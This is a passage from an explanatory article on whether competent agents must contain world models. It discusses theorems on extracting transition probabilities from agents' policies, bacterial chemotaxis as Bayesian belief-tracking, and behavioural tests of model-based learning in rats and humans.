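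But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover from behaviour a model known to be there. It does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one.

The procedure also seems to have recovered the agents' models, including their errors. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. Those errors in the agents' models would explain why deeper goals barely help once the depth reaches 50.

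### How general an agent has to be

The most direct published criticism of the theorem concerns the standard of competence it requires. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent that responds only to the current state and goal can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit as goals become deeper, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does one part of a task 99 percent as well as possible would do 1,000 repetitions of it only 0.004 percent as well as possible. This does not refute the theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but the theorem's guarantee is precise only for deep goals.

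Richens and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their proof requires competence only at a small set of goals like those about the door, and they suggest that other sets would also work. Lu and colleagues go further and require competence only at goals about one transition at a time. An agent may then have an accurate model of a few critical steps, such as unlocking a door, and a wrong model of everything else.

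The procedure makes the agent choose between *exactly* $r$ successes and *exactly* $r+1$. With the sticking door and 100 tries, an optimal robot switches its choice at $r = 70$, which gives an estimate of 0.698 with an error of at most 0.005. But the two options are almost equally likely to succeed, with probabilities of 0.087 for exactly 70 successes and 0.086 for exactly 71, so a robot with a failure rate of even 2 percent could choose either. Part of the error bound also depends only on $\delta$, so more tries do not reduce it. At a failure rate of 0.1, the procedure has a tighter error bound than the original theorem for 100 tries (0.032 against 0.048), but a looser one for 1,000 tries (0.027 against 0.015).

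Their method needs a transition's true probability to check whether an agent is competent at that transition. They accept this and describe the method as an audit in a trusted test environment. In a simulated maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, and a pen and paper at ones that had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes but often looped on the way to the pen and paper. This agent also planned with an explicit model.

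Another concern is that the goals are enormously complicated when written out in full. The formal language has no numbers, so "at most 70 times in 100 tries" must be written as a list of every permitted sequence of successes and failures. The two alternatives together contain $2^{100}$ sequences, about $10^{30}$. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. At the door, three successes in a row (probability 0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. If a robot makes both choices correctly, we can infer that $p$ lies between 0.68 and 0.72. Longer runs narrow the range further, and the error shrinks roughly as $(\log n)/n$. Richens and colleagues had already used goals of this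 form in their experiments.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes also removes two of the original assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, the analyst looks for the point where its more probable choice flips. The failure rate must now be below one half, because a robot that tosses a fair coin for every answer always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, and its answers reveal nothing. The guaranteed bound on the error is also weaker. For the door and 100 tries, it rises from 0.046 to 0.069 for an optimal agent, and from 0.059 to 0.109 at a failure rate of 0.4. An agent that chooses at random but stays within the failure limit therefore still reveals the probabilities, though less precisely.

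The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it covers even an agent whose sensors give the same reading in every state. A robot with no useful sensors can move and push at random, and sooner or later it will push the door in the hall. Each time it does, it gets through with probability 0.7, whether or not it notices. Since there is no time limit, wandering at random is as good as walking straight back, and the chances in the table stay the same. Only the first move requires any knowledge, and the analyst can again work out $p$ from the flip point.

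An analyst can extract the transition probabilities from the wandering robot's policy, but these are only one part of what an agent needs to solve a POMDP. The robot keeps no belief state and would have no use for one, so this result does not show that the agent has beliefs about where it is.

Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If goals mentioned only sensor readings and every state gave the same reading, an optimal agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the experimenter can restart the environment. Repeating the same history then lets her extract a model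 of what the agent will observe, even if the restarts are only approximate.

### Adapting to a changed environment

A year before the theorem about goals, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) kept the goal fixed and changed the environment. Its agent makes a single decision that affects its payoff but not the world, such as whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the agent scores 1 for taking the umbrella when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. An experimenter who controls the weather announces that she will make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If it naturally rains with probability $r$, an optimal agent starts taking the umbrella when $q + (1-q)r$ passes one half. If the agent switches at $q = 0.375$, the experimenter can infer that $r$ is 0.2.

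Such changes can also show what the agent treats as a cause. Someone who normally takes an umbrella when the barometer is low should ignore the barometer after hearing that the experimenter moved its needle by hand. If she still takes the umbrella, she is acting as if barometers cause rain.

Richens and Everitt prove that, except in a few finely balanced environments, optimal decisions under all changes of this kind determine the causes and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also recovered causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments.

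How much this reveals about an agent's prior knowledge depends on how the agent adapts. The mouse that keeps two running averages can adjust when the cheese is moved, but only by practising in the changed environment. After many such changes, its policies would contain information it learned from those environments. To show that an agent already had a causal model, the experimenter has to tell it about each change and record its decision before it can practise.

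Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose a door's lock and its warning light always change in the same step. An agent can plan for any goal using the transition probabilities, which give how often each combination occurs. But it cannot tell from them whether the light controls the lock or the lock controls the light, which it would need to know if someone disconnected the light.

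### Why contrived readings do not undo the result

By the specification theorem, even a deterministic policy that takes goals as inputs is uniquely optimal in some artificial environment. An observer could treat "at most 70 times in 100 tries" as a meaningless code and, without contradicting anything in the policy, say that the robot believes it will be destroyed unless it flashes its light when it receives that code.

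The analyst can rule this out because she has information besides the policy. She knows that the goals refer to a real door, because the experimenter supplied them, and that the robot is good at achieving them. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure, which infers the environment from a policy and a goal, with two familiar problems. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an environment and a policy. The specification theorem, by contrast, starts from the policy alone.

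This inference depends on the agent being competent. Suppose a robot flips at 50. If it is competent, the door opens about half the time. But the door may open 70 percent of the time and the robot may be bad at this task. At $k = 60$ it would then choose the alternative with a 2 percent chance of success and reject the one with 98 percent. Its choices are the same in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by checking how often it succeeds. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that for any set of goals at which an agent does badly enough, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour meets the standard for competence.

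Checking directly whether the robot meets the standard requires knowing the best possible chance of success, which for these goals means knowing $p$. An experimenter who can do this doesn't need to learn about the door from the robot's behaviour. She could instead extrapolate from the robot's performance on other tasks, assuming that it is equally good at this one.

Richens and colleagues also describe a version for agents with false beliefs. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model, so the robot that flips at 50 believes that the door opens half the time. This would help us find out what an agent believes, but it cannot show that the agent has a model, because that is a premise of the argument.

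### A table of answers

Suppose someone gives the robot a table listing the correct first move for every question about the door. The table has 101 rows, one for each $k$ from 0 to 100, with "beep" in the first 70 and "flash" in the rest. It is similar to, but much smaller than, the giant look-up table that the philosopher Ned Block used to challenge behavioural tests of intelligence. By following the table, the robot acts optimally, provided it also has a fixed route back to the hall.

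An analyst can extract the probability $p$ from the table as easily as from any other optimal robot, by comparing rows to find where the answers change. But no row contains the number 0.7, and the robot looks up one row at a time without comparing them. So being able to extract a model from the table does not show that the robot uses one.

If oiling the door makes it open 90 percent of the time, someone has to change 20 rows of the table from "flash" to "beep", and then correct the answers to every other goal that involves the door. In a robot that stored $p$, as the Bayesian program stores the reliability of its hearing, changing that one number would be enough.

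The best argument that a real agent would contain more than a table is that the table would be too big. Even with two states, two actions and a depth of five, the number of goals that can be written has more than 70 million digits, though many of those goals mean the same thing. No physical system could store a separate answer for each, so a system competent at all of them would have to work out its answers from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. Even the table for the door becomes a kind of model when compressed, because its 101 rows reduce to the flip point, 70, which is $p$ in hundredths.

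This argument relies on limited storage, which is not part of the theorem, and it weakens if the agent is competent only at the goals that the proof needs. In the environments with 20 states and 5 actions, a table of first moves for those goals would have about 200,000 rows, which a computer could easily store. The compact alternative could also be a collection of separate rules, each of which works for some goals, rather than a single list of probabilities used for every goal.

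Richens and colleagues accept the main limitation, that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also say the theorem supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). "Need" could suggest that the agent relies on the model when it acts, which the proof does not show. "Contain", the verb in the other title, is safer, but a reader might still expect to find the model somewhere inside the agent.

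Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept loosely defined and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires an internal belief over possible states and a mechanism that updates it as observations arrive. By that definition, neither the robot with the table nor the robot that wanders at random has a world model, although an analyst could extract the door's probability from both.

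## Bacterial navigation as a test case

Richens and colleagues' procedure requires giving the agent a list of goals, which nobody can do with a bacterium. But biologists know the chemistry of *Escherichia coli* well enough to write equations for the internal states that steer it. They can therefore compare those states with the beliefs of an agent that solves a POMDP, and they can measure how much information about the cell's surroundings reaches its interior.

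### Runs, tumbles and methylation

*E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims almost straight, and tumbles, which turn it in a random direction. In a uniform liquid, runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles 0.1 seconds, according to *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis* (2025). In a gradient of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, runs towards higher concentrations last longer, so the cell drifts up the gradient, a behaviour called chemotaxis.

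An *E. coli* cell is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends before random motion turns it, as Endres explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026). Instead, it compares the current concentration with the one a few seconds earlier, which requires memory.

The comparison takes place in an array of receptors on the cell's surface. Active receptors switch on the kinase CheA, an enzyme that makes tumbles more likely. Attractant molecules make receptors inactive, so a rise in concentration prolongs the current run. Other enzymes attach methyl groups to the receptors when activity is low and remove them when it is high. Since methylation makes receptors more active, activity returns to its resting level within about ten seconds even if the concentration stays high. The methylation level then reflects the new concentration and serves as the cell's memory.

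Yuhai Tu and colleagues published a standard model of this process in 2008. If $L$ is the attractant concentration, $m$ the methylation level and $a$ the fraction of receptors that are active, then

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{f}}, \qquad f = N(\log L - \alpha m + I), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = F(a)$$

Here $f$ is the free energy difference between active and inactive receptors, and $N$, $\alpha$ and $I$ are constants. $N$ sets the gain, meaning how strongly activity responds to a change in concentration. The feedback function $F$ is positive when activity is below its resting level and negative when it is above.

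Suppose $N = 6$, half the receptors are active, and the concentration rises by 10 percent. Then $f$ rises by $6 \ln 1.1 = 0.57$ and activity falls from 0.5 to 0.36. If the concentration then stays constant, methylation gradually returns activity to 0.5.

### The cell's decision problem

Two papers connect this chemistry to optimal decision-making. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, derived how an ideal observer would estimate the cell's swimming direction. A year later, Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, added actions and rewards. They simplify the cell's world to a line along which the concentration rises exponentially, and their POMDP has these parts:

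- The hidden state is the swimming direction $X$, which is $+1$ up the gradient and $-1$ down it. Each tumble reverses it with probability 1/2.
- The sensor value $Y$ is the logarithm of the concentration plus noise.
- The action is a tumble rate $R$.
- The reward is the distance climbed, minus a cost for departing from a reference tumble rate $R_0$.

Per unit of time, the expected reward is

$$vX - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(R \log\frac{R}{R_0} - R + R_0\right)$$

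where $v$ is the swimming speed and $\beta$ sets how cheap control is. The cost keeps the best tumble rate from being zero or infinite, but Nakamura and Kobayashi say that choosing such a cost for a living thing is not straightforward.

The cell's position is also hidden, but in an exponential gradient a micrometre of progress changes the log concentration equally everywhere, so only direction matters for later choices. The belief state is therefore a single number $Z$, the probability that the cell is swimming down the gradient. The best tumble rate depends only on $Z$, which changes as follows:

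$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = -R\left(Z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - K Z(1-Z)\frac{dY}{dt}, \qquad K = \frac{2vc}{\sigma}$$

The first term moves the belief back towards even odds, because the cell may have tumbled. This is like allowing for a flatmate who moves the keys between beeps. The second term is the Bayesian correction for new evidence. Its gain $K$ is larger when the cell swims faster, the gradient $c$ is steeper, or the noise intensity $\sigma$ is lower.

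Rewriting this equation in terms of log odds gives equations of the same form as the chemical model, as long as one leaves out the noise:

| Optimal decision-maker | *E. coli* |
|---|---|
| Probability of swimming down, $Z$ | Receptor activity, $a$ |
| Log odds of swimming up | Free energy difference, $f$ |
| Prediction from past evidence | Methylation level, $m$ |
| Gain on new evidence, $K$ | Receptor gain, $N$ |
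| Best tumble rate for each belief | Tumble rate for each activity |

On this reading, receptor activity is the cell's belief about its direction. When activity falls to 0.36 after a 10 percent rise in concentration, the cell is 64 percent confident that it is swimming up the gradient.

### Predictions and fitted numbers

Some of this correspondence would arise for almost any two-state receptor. In thermal equilibrium, the probability that such a receptor is active is an S-shaped function of its free energy, and the probability of one of two hypotheses is the same function of the log odds. The first two rows of the table are therefore weak evidence that the chemistry evolved for inference.

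The feedback function $F$ is a better test, because the chemical model does not specify its shape. The 2020 theory does:

$$F_{\text{opt}}(Z) = -\frac{R}{\kappa}\,\frac{Z - \bar p}{Z(1-Z)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the long-run probability of swimming down and $\kappa$ converts between units. This curve is shallow around one half and drops steeply near 1. Experimenters had already estimated $F$ by exposing cells to steadily changing concentrations and measuring kinase activity with FRET, a technique that detects energy passing between two fluorescent proteins. Their data have the same shallow and steep parts. Biologists suspect that a chemical change to the demethylating enzyme causes the steep part, but they don't fully understand what it is for. The theory offers a reason, and Nakamura and Kobayashi adjusted only $R/\kappa$ and $\bar p$ to fit the curve.

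The fitted numbers support the belief reading less well. They imply that $R$ is about 0.034 per second, whereas measurements of tumbling imply 0.3 to 1. On that reading, evidence fades over about 30 seconds when it should fade over 1 to 3. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that cells may tumble less in their natural surroundings, that $N$ may be larger than 6, or that evolution has optimised the network's structure but not its parameters. A larger $N$ would not explain the whole gap, since even the highest estimate they cite, 20, raises $R$ only to about 0.11.

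The fit also gives $\bar p = 0.28$, which they interpret as a prior expectation of swimming up the gradient 72 percent of the time. A cell that moved along a line and swam up the gradient that often would climb at 44 percent of its swimming speed, whereas real cells in shallow gradients climb at less than a tenth of theirs.

In the control version, the constant $R$ becomes the optimal tumble rate, which rises with $Z$. This makes the curve asymmetric without assuming an optimistic prior, and Nakamura and Kobayashi consider it a more natural explanation of the data. However, because the tumble rate is always positive, the new formula is zero only at $Z = 1/2$, whereas the measured curve crosses zero at an activity of about 0.3. The discrepancy in timing also remains, since with three adjusted parameters the reference tumble rate is 0.023 per second, or one tumble every 43 seconds. Nakamura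 and Kobayashi add that they cannot yet compare the model directly with data on the cell's motors, because its tumbles take no time.

### Bits per second

Other work measures how much information the cell's chemistry carries about its surroundings. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) defines the signal as the rate of change of log concentration. Its information rate measures how much each new moment of kinase activity adds to what an observer could already infer about the signal from earlier activity.

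They combined three sets of measurements. Tracking free-swimming cells gave the signals that cells encounter. To find the kinase's response, they fixed 442 cells in place and repeatedly raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10 percent. They measured the noise in 262 cells at constant concentration. Together these give an information rate of

$$\dot I = 0.22\, g^2 \text{ bits per second}$$

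where $g$ is the steepness of the gradient, expressed as the change in log concentration per millimetre. At $g = 0.1$ this is 0.002 bits per second, and at $g = 0.4$ it is 0.035. Deciding correctly before every tumble whether the concentration is rising would take about 1 bit per second.

The rate is low because the noise is large relative to the signal. A cell that swims straight up the steeper of these gradients for one second at 20 micrometres per second changes its kinase activity by about 0.014. In a constant concentration, the activity fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.092, nearly seven times that change.

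Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest climb that a given information rate allows:

$$\frac{v_d}{v_0} \leq B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2 \;\dot I}{12\, D_r}}$$

Here $v_d$ is the average speed up the gradient, $v_0$ is the swimming speed, and $D_r$ is how quickly random motion turns the cell. $B$ depends on how often the cell tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, climbing twice as fast requires four times as much information. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at 6 percent of swimming speed, since the cell needs only a slight bias averaged over many runs.

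They then tracked cells in four gradients, for more than 100,000 seconds of swimming in each. The cells climbed at $4.3g$ micrometres per second, which is 66 percent (standard error 5 points) of the maximum for their information rate. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) has since estimated information flows from swimming trajectories alone and also found about 0.01 bits per second. It found that bacteria can navigate equally well with different balances between the information flowing from environment to behaviour and that flowing back, so an observer can't tell which strategy a cell uses from how well it navigates.

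### The physical limit

In 1977, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense attractants about as accurately as the random arrival of molecules at the cell allows. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated how much information these arrivals contain and compared it with the information in kinase activity. In very shallow gradients, kinase activity contained at most about 1.4 percent of the information in the arrivals. The share rose to about 10 percent in a steeper gradient ($g = 0.4$), but mainly because a steep gradient is easy to detect even with a poor sensor.

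Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the cell has to work across a wide range of concentrations, that receptors for different substances share the same array, and that a better sensor might need more energy. They also reanalysed a claim that the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii* comes within a factor of about 6 of the limit. That claim depends on the assumption that cells average over separate periods of 0.1 seconds. Allowing for longer averaging puts the bacterium about 90 times further from the limit.

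Endres reports that simulated cells able to use all the information in molecule arrivals climbed a few times faster than realistic ones. But more information does not always improve navigation, because a cell's movements also affect what it senses next. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, analysed a model of a larger cell that senses a gradient across its body and tries to stay near a peak in concentration. In shallow gradients, its performance is proportional to

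$$\frac{2\,T_{\text{in}}}{x + 1/x}, \qquad x = \sqrt{(2T_{\text{out}}+1)^2 - 1}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ is the information flowing from the environment to the sensor's output, and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the information flowing from that output through the cell's movement back to the environment. For a fixed $T_{\text{in}}$, performance is greatest when $x = 1$, which means that $T_{\text{out}}$ is about 0.21. If $T_{\text{out}}$ is ten times larger, performance falls to 38 percent of its maximum. Das and ten Wolde derived a similar relation for cells that sense changes over time, and simulated *E. coli* obeyed it in shallow gradients without any fitted parameters.

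### A biased random walk

A simpler account of chemotaxis does not attribute beliefs to the cell. The cell responds to a smoothed rate of change in log concentration and tumbles less when that rate is positive. Endres (2026) emphasises in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that the cell never estimates which way the gradient points. Every direction is equally likely after a tumble, and only the length of the run depends on what the cell senses.

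In his minimal model, the average climbing speed is $v_d = \alpha' g v/2$, where $\alpha'$ is a constant describing the cell's response. The formula has no term for noise because random errors lengthen some runs and shorten others, and their effects on the average cancel. They cancel only if the gradient is shallow and each run's length changes in proportion to the sensed signal.

Endres concludes that a cell can waste most of the available information and still navigate well. This may be compatible with the finding that information limits climbing speed, although the two seem to conflict. If a cell's gain is fixed, extra noise need not change its average climb. But a cell with a quieter sensor could use a higher gain without noise overwhelming its decisions, and so climb faster.

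The slime mould *Dictyostelium* more plausibly estimates a direction than *E. coli* does. Its cells are large enough to compare concentrations across their bodies, and errors in this comparison send them the wrong way. Endres shows that their accuracy across different gradients and concentrations follows a single curve when plotted against the signal-to-noise ratio, whereas the climbing speed of *E. coli* does not.

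### Experiments that could favour the belief reading

The belief reading and the chemical model share the same equations, so recording how one cell responds to a series of concentrations cannot distinguish them. They differ in that the belief reading ties the gain and the feedback function to the cell's surroundings, while the chemical model leaves them free.

The optimal gain is $2vc/\sigma$, so it should double if the gradient is twice as steep and halve if the noise intensity doubles. An experimenter could keep populations in different gradients for many generations and then measure their gain with small steps in concentration. She would have to use the same background concentration each time, because background also affects the gain. Mattingly and colleagues found that the kinase's response to each additional molecule falls about thirteenfold between 0.1 and 10 micromolar aspartate, which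 ordinary receptor chemistry explains.

Finding that the gain stays fixed would not be enough to refute the prediction. Nakamura and Kobayashi calculated that a filter with a fixed gain never performs worse when the signal becomes clearer, although it performs worse than a retuned filter. A population in a variable environment might therefore benefit from keeping its gain low.

The cell's memory offers another test of the belief reading. If the memory is a belief, it should fade as fast as the swimming direction changes, so cells that tumble less should adapt more slowly. Bacteria tumble less in solutions of long-chain molecules, and tumbling rates also vary among cells in the same population. If the adaptation rate fell in proportion to the tumbling rate, this would support the belief reading, because the chemical model doesn't require it.

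*Optimal Cell Shape for Accurate Chemical Gradient Sensing in Eukaryote Chemotaxis* (2025) makes a similar prediction about timing for larger cells. In its model, a cell alternates between running and expanding. The cell senses best while expanded, so it should update its memory then and preserve it during the run.

Disabling the motors would be a stricter test of whether a single bacterium uses a model of its own movements. In the chemical model, methylation depends only on receptor activity, so a cell that could no longer tumble would keep discarding old evidence as quickly as before. An agent that could revise its model would retain the evidence longer, because its direction would change only through random motion. If the cell's memory did not lengthen, the cell might still have a model fixed by evolution.

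### Optimality, inference and representation

Whether *E. coli* behaves almost optimally depends on where an observer draws the boundary between the cell and its environment. If the observer treats kinase activity as the sensor values, a typical cell climbs a gradient at two thirds of the best possible speed. If the observer treats arriving molecules as the sensor values, the cell uses about 1 percent of the information in a shallow gradient. Neither result meets Biehl and Virgo's requirement of exact optimality for the goal of climbing the gradient.

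The bacterium's goal is also uncertain. Endres cites one proposal that cells maximise the least attractant they could encounter across all possible environments, and another that occasional very long runs help them explore. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) cites a study in which bacteria transmitted predictive information optimally given their limited resources. Resource limits are reasonable constraints, but an observer who can add constraints freely can make almost any cell appear optimal.

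The claim that the chemistry computes a posterior is separate, because a cell could compute one accurately and then use it badly. The shape of the feedback function is the best evidence for this claim, but the mismatch in timing counts against it. Noise in the kinase also rules out the exact Bayesian updating that Virgo and colleagues require. At most, receptor activity is a noisy approximation to the posterior under a model in which the cell changes direction much less often than it really does.

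Whether the cell represents its swimming direction is a separate question. Receptor activity carries information about that direction, and the cell uses this information, since changes in activity change how often it tumbles. When experimenters raise the attractant concentration around a cell stuck to glass, its receptor activity falls just as it would if the cell were swimming up a gradient. If this activity is interpreted as a belief, the cell now has a false belief about its own movement. But the rise in concentration is enough to predict the same response without attributing a belief to the cell.

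Receptor activity, like the angle of the Watt governor's arms, reflects the current situation and not the effects of actions. The closest thing to a model of what tumbling does is the feedback function, whose shape depends on enzymes that the cell cannot adjust to suit a new goal. An analyst who assumed that the cell was optimal could derive a turning rate from that function, but she would conclude that the cell reverses direction about once a minute, when in the laboratory it does so every few seconds.

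## Behavioural tests for internal models in animals

*E. coli* cannot take on a new goal, but a rat can learn that a food it used to like now makes it ill. Researchers use changes like this to find out whether an animal has learned only which actions bring rewards or also knows what they lead to. They train the animal, change one thing, and watch what it does before it can learn from the results. The timing matters because even the mouse with two running averages eventually adapts.

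The usual alternative to a model is model-free learning, in which the animal stores a value $Q(a)$ for each action and adjusts it after each outcome:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The animal tends to choose the action with the highest value, but that value contains no record of what the action led to. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it has to choose.

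### Learning a maze without food

Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* summarises an experiment that the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in 1930. Hungry rats in three groups each ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found none until day 11. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that on day 12, after a single reward, the third group did as well as the group that had found food every day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout but had no reason to use it until they found food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

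A model-free learner would struggle to improve so quickly. Suppose the maze has six turns and the learner updates the value of each turn from the value of the next. The first rewarded run then raises only the value of the last turn, and the value of the first turn doesn't rise until the sixth. The learner could instead credit every turn it made on a rewarded run, but it would then also credit turns into dead ends.

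The experiment does not show that the rats could work out a route. They may already have formed a habit of avoiding the dead ends, and food may only have made them more eager to reach the end of the maze. To rule this out, an experimenter has to make a change that affects one action and not another.

### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made some of the rats ill by injecting them with lithium chloride after they were given pellets, until these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats were given the lever again, it delivered nothing, and those that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed it less than the others.

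The design depends on the lever delivering no pellets during the test. If pressing had still produced pellets, a model-free rat could have learned to press less from each unpleasant one. But the illness had never followed a press, so the stored value of pressing should have been as high as before. To press less, a rat had to connect the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their new value.

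Illness might also make a rat less active in general. To control for this, experimenters usually train the rat on two levers that deliver different flavours and then devalue only one flavour (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015, *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*). A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers equally, while a rat that knows which lever produces which flavour will prefer the lever for the flavour that was not devalued. Experimenters have found this preference even without illness, by letting rats eat their fill of one food shortly before the test.

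After extensive training, rats can lose this sensitivity and keep pressing for a food they no longer want. An observer who saw only the training sessions would have trouble telling these rats from the others, since both press for food. The test is therefore evidence about how a particular rat controls one action at one stage of its training. A rat that does adapt uses a world model in a modest sense, because it needs to know only that this lever produces that food.

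### Two choices in a row

Devaluation provides only one brief test, because the animal then starts to learn that the lever delivers nothing. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a two-step task that repeats a similar test on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70 percent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the person picks one, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so there is always something new to learn.

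The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses right, lands unusually on the pink screen, and wins. Model-free learning raises the value of the choice she made, so she becomes more likely to choose right again. A planner instead calculates the value of each first choice from where it leads:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the best option on screen $s$. If the win raises the value of the pink screen from 0.5 to 0.6, the value of left rises by $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and that of right by only 0.03. The planner therefore becomes more likely to choose left, even though right has just led to a win. A loss after a rare transition has the opposite effect.

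Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On average they repeated a first choice more often after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, with median weights of 61 percent for model-free values and 39 percent for model-based ones. The planning effect was positive for ten of the seventeen people, and seven of these also repeated first choices more often after a win.

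Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region associated with learning from reward, to follow only the model-free values. Instead, it reflected both kinds of value, and more model-based activity went with more model-based choices. This makes two separate brain systems less likely, and means that the 61 percent should not be read as the share of choices made by a habit system. Akam and colleagues mention a proposal that apparently model-free choices come from planning over whole sequences of actions, which is another reason for caution.

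### Habits that look like plans

Daw and colleagues had told the participants that each first choice led mostly to one screen, though not which one, and that this would not change. Animals cannot be given these instructions, so they need long training. The original task also gives them little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner earned a reward on 55.7 percent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 percent.

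They therefore studied a simpler version in which planning helps more. Action A leads to place *a* 80 percent of the time, and action B leads to place *b* equally often. One place gives a reward on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The planner received a reward on 64.9 percent of trials, compared with 59.4 percent for the model-free learner.

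But the change created two problems, the first of which is statistical. A purely model-free learner appeared to respond to rare transitions, although its values ignored them. When it strongly preferred an action, that action was usually the right one, and the right action is rewarded more often after common transitions than after rare ones. The learner then repeated the action because of its strong preference, but this looked like an effect of the transition. The analysis can correct for this by including whether each choice was the right one.

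The second problem is more serious, because some learners respond to rare transitions without predicting where their actions lead. Akam and colleagues describe one that treats the last trial as a cue and learns four rules:

| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward at *a* | A |
| No reward at *a* | B |
| Reward at *b* | B |
| No reward at *b* | A |

If this learner chooses A, lands at *b* by a rare transition and finds a reward, it switches to B, as the planner would. Given enough trials, ordinary model-free learning can produce the four rules, which form a reactive mapping from the last trial to the next choice. An experimenter can still distinguish this learner from a planner, because trials before the last one don't affect its choices but have a gradually fading influence on a planner's.

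A more sophisticated imitator tracks the probability that *a* is currently the better place, updating it by Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds, a reward at *a* raises this probability to 0.8, and allowing for a 1 in 50 chance that the better place has just switched lowers it to 0.79. The imitator then mostly chooses A when *a* is probably better and B when *b* is. It got about as many rewards as the planner, and its choices depended on past trials in nearly the same way. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two by fitting both strategies to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but they warn that real data sets are much smaller and that animals may mix strategies.

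This imitator complicates the meaning of "model-based". It has a belief state about a hidden feature of the world but never uses the transition probabilities. The planner has the transition probabilities but no belief state, because it only keeps running averages of the reward at each place. A full solution to a POMDP would generally use both a belief state and transition probabilities. So evidence that an animal infers hidden states is not evidence that it predicts the effects of its actions, and vice versa.

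Akam and colleagues doubt that these strategies explain the original results in people, who had instructions and only about 200 trials. The worry is greater for animals with months of practice. Their proposed remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time as well, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. The right action then depends on two things that change independently:

| | A usually leads to *a* | A usually leads to *b* |
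|---|---|---|
| *a* pays more | A | B |
| *b* pays more | B | A |

A reward at *a* no longer favours A unless A currently leads there. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such a task and explains that the reversals stop an animal from using a fixed rule to get from the place of reward to the next choice, but still allow it to plan. An animal could in principle learn the four cells of the table as four hidden situations, each with its own response, but that is considerably harder.

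### Evidence that animals infer hidden states

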